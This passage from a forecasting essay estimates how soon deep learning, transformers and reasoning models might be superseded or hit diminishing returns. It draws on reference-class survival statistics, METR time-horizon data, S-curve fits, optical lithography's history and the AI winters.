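The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Monton and Kierland quote, makes a simpler objection. He expects that most biologists, if told to use Gott's rule when they have no data, would answer that "you should go out and get some". Monton and Kierland reply that data can be hard to get and that the rule is still useful in the meantime. For AI, the lifetimes of earlier methods and technologies already provide some data, and a forecaster who trusts those comparisons can use the measured distribution of lifetimes instead of the one the rule assumes.

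## Which set of past cases is the right comparison?

Technologies that competed within a single market, such as types of lamp or screen, are the best comparison for deep learning. Twelve of their 19 entry gaps lasted at least as long as deep learning has so far. Two of those 12 ended within the next five years, which suggests a 17% chance that a successor to deep learning will appear by the end of 2031. Transformers and reasoning models resemble other kinds of cases, which are too few for a useful estimate.

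Choosing a comparison group is an old problem in philosophy, known as the reference class problem. Anything we want to forecast belongs to many groups with different records. Suppose a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of reaching 80. Women, smokers and marathon runners have different survival rates. Hardly anyone shares all of her traits, so the group that matches her best has the least data.

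Many philosophers treat this as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that most rival theories face a version of it. He answers that every probability depends on a condition. The woman has one chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs. Neither is her "true" chance, and she must still decide which one to act on.

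*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a comparison set for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The tools therefore help an insurer more than someone forecasting three AI eras, none of which has ended.

The choice of comparison class can easily affect a forecast more than everything else in it. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimates when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. It considers several classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. These classes suggested a chance of success in the first year of research from one in 1,000 to one in 100, which led to a 1.5% to 9% chance of success by 2036.

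### Four candidates

Four sets of past cases are plausible comparisons for AI. They differ in how broad the technologies are, how the technologies' regimes end, how fast research inputs grow and how many cases each set contains.

| Class | Breadth | Usual ending | Growth of inputs | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide technologies, such as electricity | The whole economy | Rare, because the technology becomes infrastructure | Slow | Few, and many are still running |
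| Technologies within a market | The working principle of one product | A rival goes on sale | Unknown, but probably slower than in AI | 19 completed gaps and 6 open ones |
| Computing hardware | One component of a computer | New machines use a different component | Fast | 3 completed and 1 still running |
| AI methods | One method in a field or task | Another method gets better results | Slow at first, now very fast | 5 in Hao's list, or 4 on single tasks |

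Nothing has replaced electricity in the 144 years since the first public power stations opened in 1882. In that time, engineers have changed how they generate it and introduced four new kinds of electric lamp. AI as a whole is comparable to electricity, while deep learning is comparable to one kind of lamp. Anyone who compares deep learning with electricity has already assumed that no other way of building AI will replace it.

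Research inputs also grow slowly across the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the effective number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

Technologies within a market are a closer match in breadth. But Sood and colleagues have no data on research spending, so we can only guess how the inputs compare. If research on lamps grew by 4.3% a year, the average Davidson cites for all US research from 1930 to 2014, yearly effort rose 2.3-fold over a typical gap of 20 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort at leading AI companies triples every year. At that rate, it rises 2.3-fold in about nine months.

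Computing hardware improves at a pace closer to AI's, but still slower. Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage capacity took 28 months to double, which is slower than any common version of Moore's law. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that AI training efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles in less than eight months.

Earlier AI methods are the closest match in subject, and they ended with the kind of event we want to forecast, another method getting better results. But most of them date from when the field was small. Davidson's sources put the growth in AI researchers before 2021 at between 3% and 21% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies has since doubled or tripled every year. OpenAI's spending on computing is also tripling every year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This growth could bring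 a successor sooner, or help companies get more out of deep learning.

### Which class suits which era?

The market technologies are the best comparison for deep learning. Sood and colleagues define a new technology as one that works on a different principle, as a successor to deep learning would have to, and no other class has as many cases that reached deep learning's age. The hidden Markov models and phrase-based systems that deep learning displaced are closer in subject, but they are only two cases.

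The match has two weaknesses, with opposite effects on the forecast. AI's inputs grow faster than those in the past cases, which is a reason to expect a shorter wait for a rival. But each gap ends when a rival first goes on sale, and deep learning could keep its lead long after that.

Transformers have more in common with the switches in early computers. Engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors in machines that otherwise worked in much the same way, and a successor to the transformer could likewise be a neural network with different connections. The recurrent networks that transformers replaced are another case of this kind. But transformers have already outlasted all of these cases except the integrated circuit, which is still in use after 65 years. We can't estimate how likely transformers are to be replaced in the next five years from a single surviving case.

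Reasoning models are defined by how developers train them, and none of the four classes covers training methods well. The nearest earlier case is the training on human feedback that produced the chatbots of 2022. Reasoning training did not displace it, since developers still use both. A list of past training methods would probably include many that stayed in use after newer ones arrived, and people would disagree about when each one stopped being the leading method.

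### Conditional survival

Once we have chosen a class, we can account for the era's age by calculating conditional survival. We keep only the cases that lasted at least as long as the era has, then count how many of those ended within the next five years. Caves applied the same formula to the 12-year-old dog, but here we use the measured lifetimes of technologies.

Deep learning is 14.2 years old. Seven of the 19 gaps were shorter than that. The other 12 were 15, 16, 20, 22, 24, 24, 29, 33, 38, 45, 58 and 142 years. Two of these were shorter than 19.2 years. Fibre optics followed copper and aluminium wire after 15 years, and holographic memory followed magneto-optical memory after 16. The chance that a successor follows deep learning within the next five years is therefore two in 12.

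| Era | Gaps at least as long | Closed within five more years | Chance | Age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 12 | 2 | 17% | 26% |
| Transformers | 13 | 1 | 8% | 34% |
| Reasoning models | 17 | 4 | 24% | 69% |

The transformer figure should be at least as high as the deep learning figure, since the transformer era is part of the deep learning era. It comes out too low because only one gap happened to close between 9.5 and 14.5 years. Pooling the years from 9.5 to 19.2 gives a steadier estimate. In that range, three gaps closed in a total of about 113 years of waiting, which is a rate of 2.7% a year, or about 12% over five years for both eras.

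The deep learning figure is also sensitive to the choice of dates. If we date LED lighting to 1971, as Sood and Tellis do, the wait for microwave lamps shrinks from 24 years to 18. Three of the 12 gaps then end soon enough, instead of two, and the chance rises from 17% to 25%.

### How the gaps compare with the age rule

The gaps give a lower risk than the age rule for all three eras. The rule assumes that a regime will probably last about as long again as it already has, which implies that short lifetimes greatly outnumber long ones. Under the rule, half the regimes that reach 2.2 years should end by 4.4 years, but only three of the 17 gaps that reached 2.2 years closed by then. For deep learning, the two methods agree much better over a longer period. Of the 12 gaps that reached 14.2 years, six closed within another 14.2 years, which matches the rule's even chance.

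Luck could explain much of the remaining disagreement. A standard 95% range for the underlying chance runs from 2% to 48% for deep learning, from 0.2% to 36% for transformers and from 7% to 50% for reasoning models. The age rule's figure falls outside the range only for reasoning models, where it was probably too high anyway. The ranges should probably be wider, because gaps in the same market tend to be similar.

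Recent gaps suggest a higher risk. Sood and colleagues expected newer technologies to improve faster because research budgets, laboratories and tools had improved and more countries were doing research. Their data supported this. If successors also arrive faster now, the 11 gaps that began after 1960 are a better guide than the whole list. Only four of them lasted as long as deep learning has so far, and two of those closed within the next five years. That raises the chance to 50%, though it rests on very few cases.

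### When deep learning has outlived every case

Hao's list, which gives each decade of AI research one leading technique, provides no estimate for deep learning because none of its five completed regimes lasted as long as deep learning already has. The longest lasted about 12 years.

The same list gives absurdly confident forecasts for the younger eras. All five techniques lost their lead between 9.5 and 14.5 years after gaining it, so the transformer era, now 9.5 years old, would be certain to end within five years. None lost it between 2.2 and 7.2 years, so the reasoning-model era, now 2.2 years old, would be certain to last at least five more.

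The leads on single tasks are hardly more useful, since only one of the four was longer than deep learning's has been so far.

A forecaster could use Laplace's rule of succession to get a probability even from an empty class. The rule adds one imaginary ending and one imaginary survival to the count. It turns two in 12 into three in 14, or 21%, which is sensibly cautious for a small sample. When there are no past cases, it gives 50%, which comes entirely from the imaginary ones.

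Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows that Laplace's rule can give badly wrong forecasts. Under the rule, the researchers who founded the field in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. To avoid such forecasts, Davidson replaced the rule's starting figure with one drawn from historical cases, but that again requires choosing a class of cases to compare with.

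### Three biases

The easiest bias to correct comes from leaving out censored cases, where a technology still had no successor when the data ended in 2009. The latest technology in each of the six markets is such a case, and these open gaps had lasted 5, 7, 20, 27, 29 and 30 years. Leaving them out makes an early end look too likely, because it removes only technologies that had not yet been replaced. The table shows the effect of including them.

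| Gaps used | Deep learning | Transformers | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All completed gaps | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| All gaps, including open ones | 2 of 16 (13%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Completed gaps that began after 1960 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Gaps that began after 1960, including open ones | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

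The correction matters most for the recent gaps, because all six open gaps, those where no other technology had yet followed, began after 1960. It lowers deep learning's chance from 50% to 25%, so leaving out the open gaps accounts for much of the apparent acceleration.

Another bias arises because long regimes fill more years than short ones, so a random moment will usually fall in a long one. For printers, the first gap lasted 22 years, the second lasted one year and the third lasted three. A random moment in those 26 years had an 85% chance of falling in the first gap. Across all 19 gaps, the average length is 26 years, but the gap containing a randomly chosen year lasts 64 years on average.

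A list of technologies that lead today contains too many long-lasting ones, which makes an early end to deep learning look less likely than it is. Electricity and the integrated circuit come to mind as comparisons partly because they have lasted. Sood and colleagues' data mostly avoid this bias because the data include each new technology in a market, however soon the next one followed.

Once we have dropped the cases that ended too early, we can use the remaining lifetimes as they are. We don't also need to correct for having found deep learning in the middle of its life, because two effects cancel. A regime that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be running when someone looks, and Caves adds a factor for this that was missing from a derivation Gott had endorsed. But someone who finds the longer regime running is half as likely to find it in its 15th year, because it runs for twice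 as many years.

The third bias comes from hindsight, because historians decide afterwards where one regime ended and the next began. Hao reports that neural networks peaked briefly in the 1980s, the decade the list assigns to knowledge-based systems. Many of the techniques date from the 1950s and went in and out of favour, so a change in the dominant technique could be a revival of an old idea.

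Dividing this history into decades can split long regimes into short ones, which makes an early end look too likely. If we merge the two symbolic decades and the two statistical ones, the completed regimes lasted about 12, 20 and 22 years. Two of them lasted longer than deep learning has led so far, and neither ended within five years of reaching deep learning's current age. The estimated chance that deep learning's lead will end in the next five years is therefore 0%, whereas before merging we had no estimate.

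Hindsight can also have the opposite effect, because historians tend to forget methods that led the field only briefly. Reasoning models already count as an era after 2.2 years, but a historian in 2050 might treat them as a phase of the transformer era or leave them out. If the list omits past methods that looked equally important at the time, a young era will seem less likely to end than it is. A fixed definition, such as Sood and colleagues' requirement of a new scientific principle, limits both distortions.

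### Counting research effort instead of years

How we measure a method's age can matter as much as which class of past cases we choose. If researchers use up a method's best ideas as they work on it, the total research effort spent on it may be a better guide than its age in years. The age rule then gives deep learning an even chance of ending by the time cumulative research effort has doubled. If that effort grows by 30% a year, the median time left falls from 14 years to ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years, and the chance of ending within five years rises from 26% to 73%. The median would be 6.6 years with the 11% growth that Davidson preferred for AI researchers, and less than eight months with the yearly tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

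It isn't obvious which kind of effort to count. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that AI patents and publications double about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting computing power, though the last figure also allowed for a later start. Growth rates can also change. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* sets out the case for expecting growth of three or four times a year to slow as AI companies become very large and use up the easy technical gains.

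Measuring age by cumulative research effort would also have predicted deep learning's survival less well so far than measuring it in years. In January 2019, the age rule would have given deep learning a 13% chance of still leading today if cumulative effort grew 30% a year, compared with 44% using calendar years. A proper test would require measuring the lifetimes of past technologies in researcher-years too.

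## Does the record point to an early end to current returns?

The record suggests that returns from current methods will eventually fall, but it gives little reason to expect this soon. The most specific forecast of a plateau failed within months. A curve that researchers fitted in February 2026 implied that AI models would never reliably complete software tasks longer than about five hours, but by November the best models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. It is less clear whether the same amount of research effort still produces as much progress as it used to, because companies now put in far more effort.

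### Why returns might fall soon

Most methods improve more slowly as they age, and several of AI's earlier methods led the field for only about a decade. In 2021 the AI100 panel and Thompson and colleagues both expected deep learning to run into limits. A more specific worry is that much of the progress since 2024 came from a change that companies can make only once.

METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate across task lengths and finds the length at which the rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

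METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, used METR's revised data and found a doubling every three and a half months since 2024, or about tenfold a year. Progress has also sped up outside METR's tasks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

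o1 owed little of its advantage to extra computing power. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes it to the new type of training. Reasoning training then used so little computing power that companies could multiply it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

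*METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, probably back to a doubling every seven months. Two years at the faster pace would still make horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain that would take roughly two years at the old rate. On this view, reasoning training moved AI ahead by about two years but did not permanently change its rate of progress.

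A reader of the essay saw a possible sign of the slowdown in METR's stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. It barely moved for a while after GPT-4, then rose quickly, and seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 50% measure showed no such change, and the essay's author wanted more data before drawing a conclusion.

The acceleration Epoch AI found began five months before o1 came out, which weakens the argument. Reasoning training may not be the whole explanation, and whatever else contributed might last longer.

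### How quickly reasoning training could catch up

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from 2025, estimated when the compute used for reasoning training would catch up with that of the largest training runs. OpenAI had said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly referred to reasoning training alone. The best-documented comparison was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as capable as o1. Its reasoning training took roughly 6 × 10²³ calculations and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ calculations, at least 170 times as many.

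If reasoning training started at DeepSeek-R1's level and kept growing tenfold every four months, while the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, reasoning training would catch up in about 11 months. Its growth would then fall from 1,000-fold a year to fourfold.

Charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek suggest that each tenfold increase in reasoning training adds about the same amount to a model's score in mathematics. At first, companies could make such an increase every four months. At fourfold growth a year, it takes 20 months. If computing power were the only source of improvement, scores would then rise one-fifth as fast.

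Even fourfold growth may not last. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed how long the largest training runs could keep growing at their recent rate of about fivefold a year. Part of that growth came from making each run longer. Edelman thought runs would soon stop getting longer, because a company that waits six months for a run to finish delays its product and misses out on better chips and methods. Without longer runs, growth would be between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 25 to 30 months.

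Reasoning training also needs difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI thought developers might struggle to find or generate enough of them. It was unsure how well the training would carry over from mathematics and programming to tasks with less definite answers. But it acknowledged that most of the gains so far might have come from better data and algorithms rather than more computing power. In that case, progress could continue at about the same speed after the catching up ended.

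By this timetable, reasoning training should have caught up around the first half of 2026. Leading companies don't publish how they divide their computing power, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

### The S-curve and its ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's own data fit an early plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic S-curve:

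h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The horizon's growth, measured in hours, speeds up until the turning point and then slows. Ge and colleagues put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so we can estimate this curve's ceiling by doubling its value there. METR measured a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The curve passes close to the recent models and was lower at its turning point in June than in August, so its value at the turning point must be less than about two hours and 20 minutes. The ceiling is therefore below five hours.

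In December 2025, METR had already published a result near that ceiling, a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. That estimate was very uncertain, and the top of its original range was 4.4 times the central figure, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). But two weeks after Ge and colleagues' paper appeared, METR published a horizon of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

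METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than five times the S-curve's ceiling. The table compares this with four projections from early 2026. One comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an online essay whose author had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40.

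| Projection or result | Time horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | Under 5 hours | Any date |
| Ge and colleagues' two-part model | About 7 hours | July 2026 |
| METR's original seven-month trend | Under 20 hours | End of 2026 |
| *I underestimated AI capabilities again* | 24 hours | End of 2026 |
| METR's result | Up to 27 hours | November 2026 |

The comparison isn't exact, because METR had to change its tasks. In May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on the older set, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks. The pace is also hard to judge from the headline figures, because they measure performance on different tasks. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be about one doubling in eight months, much slower than METR's estimate. Still, the 12-hour result came from the older tasks and was already more than twice the S-curve's ceiling.

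### Base ability and reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues' second model treats AI ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers pre-training and other improvements that don't involve reasoning. The reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. Each part follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. A fit to METR's data puts the base part's turning point in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, and the reasoning part's on 6 June 2026.

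In this account, the exponential is smooth only because reasoning happened to take over just as base models began to flatten. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this idea for a product of several S-curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced turning points. The growth rate is highest at the start and falls by a step each time a technology matures. After the last turning point, growth stops unless somebody invents another technology. A forecaster who extends METR's trend is therefore assuming there will be further inventions as important as reasoning training.

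That is a useful way to think about the three AI eras, but the fitted model also underestimated progress. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5's result gives roughly seven hours on that date, but Opus 4.6 had already exceeded that by five hours in February. The model's reasoning component could at most double after its turning point, so if base ability had nearly stopped rising, the plateau would be around 14 hours, half of what METR reported in November.

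The S-curve looked better than the exponential partly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. Its typical error was about five minutes, compared with 14 for the two-part model and 18 for METR's exponential. But a five-minute error hardly matters for an AI model with a two-hour horizon and is enormous for an early one with a horizon of a few seconds. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every AI model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested all the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

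They also said they were only trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast. The later conference version has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still places the turning point in the past. The new measurements are strong evidence against that claim. They don't refute the broader argument that growth depends on new inventions, since a new source of progress may have arrived in 2026 without a name or a launch date.

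### Four curves that fit equally well

A failed S-curve does not show that the exponential will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis from early 2026, fitted four curves to METR's revised data and found that all four fitted about equally well. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In one curve, ability rises in a straight line, which gives an exponential time horizon. Two others could bend upwards, and the fourth levels off.

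They gave very different forecasts. The table shows when each curve expects models to complete tasks of a given length half the time.

| Path of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the straight line or a slight upward bend would probably fit best if the results went back to 2019. When the older AI models were then added to the analysis, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

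The reason lies in the logistic formula. Long before the turning point, the curve is almost identical to an exponential:

h ≈ e^(δ₁d + δ₂ + ln γ)

We can estimate the sum of δ₂ and ln γ from the data, but not how much each contributes. Early growth looks the same whether the ceiling is low and close or high and far away. METR avoids logistic curves for this reason, since small differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. The same problem makes it hard to rule out a ceiling. METR accurately reported that it had seen no sign of a slowdown, but a distant ceiling would not yet have produced one.

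The human completion times add more uncertainty. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that only about 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, the curve will bend even if the pace of AI progress hasn't changed.

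### The limit of optical lithography

Forecasts based on physical limits have also been wrong, though they should be more reliable than fitted curves. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examines optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. From 1977 onwards, experts predicted that X-rays or electron beams would soon replace light, because their much shorter wavelengths could print smaller patterns, which make faster chips.

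The experts had a well-established formula for the smallest feature that an aligner can print:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens, the resist and the rest of the process. In 1977, experts took k₁ to be 1.0 and the largest practical numerical aperture to be 0.167. Aligners used light with a wavelength of 0.436 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which gave a resolution of 0.436 / 0.167, or 2.6 microns. The shortest wavelength that seemed usable was about 0.24 microns, which put the limit of optical lithography at 0.24 / 0.167, or 1.44 microns.

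The aperture of 0.167 seemed secure for two separate reasons. The leading aligners used mirrors to focus light, and it was very hard to build such machines with a larger aperture. Larger lenses also reduce the depth of focus, the distance by which the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chip makers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution. If we divide the depth-of-focus formula by the resolution formula, with k₁ at 1.0, the wavelength cancels and leaves 0.5 / numerical aperture. This ratio is at least 3 only if the aperture is no more than 0.167, so even a perfect lens with a larger aperture would apparently have been useless.

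All of these assumptions except the one about wavelength turned out to be wrong. Aligners with refractive lenses, which bend light through glass, arrived in 1978 and could have much larger apertures. Nikon and Canon then entered the industry and greatly improved the lenses. Chip makers learned to position wafers so precisely that they needed a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control also lowered k₁.

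| Assumptions | Wavelength in microns | Numerical aperture | k₁ | Resolution in microns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligners of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Limit predicted in 1977 | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses and less depth of focus | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and control, in factories | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The same, in research laboratories | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

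The limit fell sixfold even though the wavelength, which experts had treated as the barrier, did not change. Larger lenses lowered the limit by a factor of three and the lower k₁ by a factor of two. By 1994, experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns and expected the leading chip makers to give up optical lithography within three or four years. They were also wrong about this, since chip makers in the early 2000s were still using ultraviolet light and printing features smaller than 0.2 microns.

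The formula was correct throughout, but experts put the wrong numbers into it, using values that described the machines and factories of the day. Henderson argues that years of small improvements had made those numbers so familiar that people mistook them for physical limits. If X-rays had taken over in the 1980s as planned, historians would probably have concluded that optical lithography had reached a limit set by the wavelength of light.

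Estimates of deep learning's limits have the same weakness. Thompson and colleagues' ninth-power law described what researchers had achieved with the methods available by 2021, much as a k₁ of 1.0 described what factories could achieve in 1977. Estimates of the supply of checkable problems for reasoning training could also reflect current methods, because that supply depends on how well people and AI systems can write new problems, which can improve.

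Lithography is only one case, though, and Henderson studied it because its survival was surprising. The same paper cites a historian's account of aircraft engineers who used basic physics to predict the limits of piston engines. The airspeed record shows that their forecast held up well. So a claim about limits is worth taking seriously if every number in it holds up when checked, including those that depend on users and suppliers.

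### Progress can continue while returns fall

Optical lithography kept its lead, but its returns diminished. Aligners in the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features of 10 to 15 microns. By 1994 they cost $2 million to $3 million and printed features of less than one micron. Henderson's chart of feature size against cumulative research effort shows rapid early gains and much slower ones later. A forecaster in 1977 should have predicted that optical lithography would keep its lead but that further progress would be more expensive.

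The same question applies to AI, because time horizons measure progress but not the effort behind it. Companies have been increasing their computing power several-fold a year, and AI systems have begun to add to the research effort. So r could be falling even if the doubling time stays constant.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the most direct evidence so far. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to three times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.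 Faster progress also doesn't show that returns have improved, because extra research effort from AI would explain it too.

Progress looks weaker on work that a computer can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Reasoning training is hardest to apply to such work, so these results fit the worry that its gains won't extend beyond tasks that are easy to check.

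*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend on METR's scale implied. A constant gap would only mean that real work is messier than a test, but because the gap widened, returns on ordinary research tasks may already be lower than that trend suggests, though four months is a short period.

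### What lifetimes leave out

The lifetimes of past technologies can't show whether current returns will end early, because they measure the time until a technology was displaced, and returns can fall long before that or stay high until it happens. Expert systems stalled before they lost their lead. Other technologies kept improving. Henderson cites a study by Utterback and Kim which found that household iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting all improved markedly once electric or diesel rivals appeared, but were displaced anyway, so a forecaster watching only their performance would have been most optimistic near the end.

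The age rule gives a 26% chance that deep learning will lose its lead within five years, and the data on market technologies give 17%. The chance that returns will fall in that time is probably higher, because pauses between improvements were much more common than successors in the hardware data.

Progress also seems much more likely to slow than to hit a ceiling. Total computing power can't grow several-fold a year indefinitely, and the share used for reasoning training can't grow faster than the total for long. These are reasons to expect slower growth, but nobody has identified a limit that would stop it. *METR Time Horizons* predicted only a return to the old, slower pace. That slowdown had not appeared in METR's trend by November 2026, but the forecast has another year to run.

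Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 270 hours after a year of doubling every 3.6 months, but about 90 hours at the old pace of doubling every seven months. METR could distinguish between these rates by the end of 2027 if it can find enough tasks that take people several weeks and pay enough people to complete them.

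## If returns stalled, how long might the wait for a successor be?

If returns on deep learning stalled, progress could resume within months if researchers had already found a successor, but the wait could be ten years or more if they had not. AI has switched methods both quickly and slowly in the past. Transformers replaced recurrent networks in translation about a year after recurrent networks had become the dominant method there, but 26 years passed between the method that made deep networks trainable and the result that made researchers switch to them.

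Before a successor leads, someone must have the idea, an experiment must show that it beats the existing method, and developers must scale it up. Each step can cause a wait, but these waits can start before the old method stalls. The transition gap is only the waiting that remains after the stall.

### Dating the three waits

The idea behind deep learning came in stages. Alexander dates multi-layer networks to 1967. Two years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. More layers remove that limit, but it was unclear how to adjust the weights when many paths connect an input to an output. *Between the Booms*, Thomas Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, dates the solution to a 1986 article on backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers to calculate each weight's contribution.

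The wait for proof was longer. Bell Labs had a neural network reading cheques commercially by 1996, but it only had to recognise ten digits, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, they still lacked enough data for most tasks. The web eventually supplied the data, and chips designed for video games provided cheap computing power. AlexNet used both in 2012, and almost every entrant in the next year's ImageNet contest used neural networks.

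| Method | Wait for a usable idea | Wait for proof | Wait for scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 19 years (1967 to 1986) | 26 years (1986 to 2012) | About 1 year (2012 to 2013) |
| Transformers | – | None (the 2017 paper included the proof) | 5 years (2017 to ChatGPT in 2022) |

The figures in the last column depend on what counts as scaled up. Deep learning became the dominant approach to image recognition within a year, but it took longer to spread to other tasks. Transformers were already the leading method in language modelling by 2018, so the five-year figure measures the wait for a successful product rather than the wait to become the leading method.

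### Were the AI winters gaps in progress or in money?

People often call AI's funding slumps "AI winters" and date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Haigh rejects the first winter and thinks the second lasted about two decades.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories probably lost funding in the 1970s. In 1973 a report commissioned by a British research council attacked the country's leading AI laboratory, and the US Congress barred the military's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. But the field as a whole kept growing. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the winter.

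The second slump was real, and Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. The computer maker DEC said its systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain them, more than most other companies could afford. The US military gave up its main project for a self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

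Other methods kept improving during those years. By 1984, a statistical system at IBM could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech. Statistical methods had also become mainstream for analyzing written language by about 1992.

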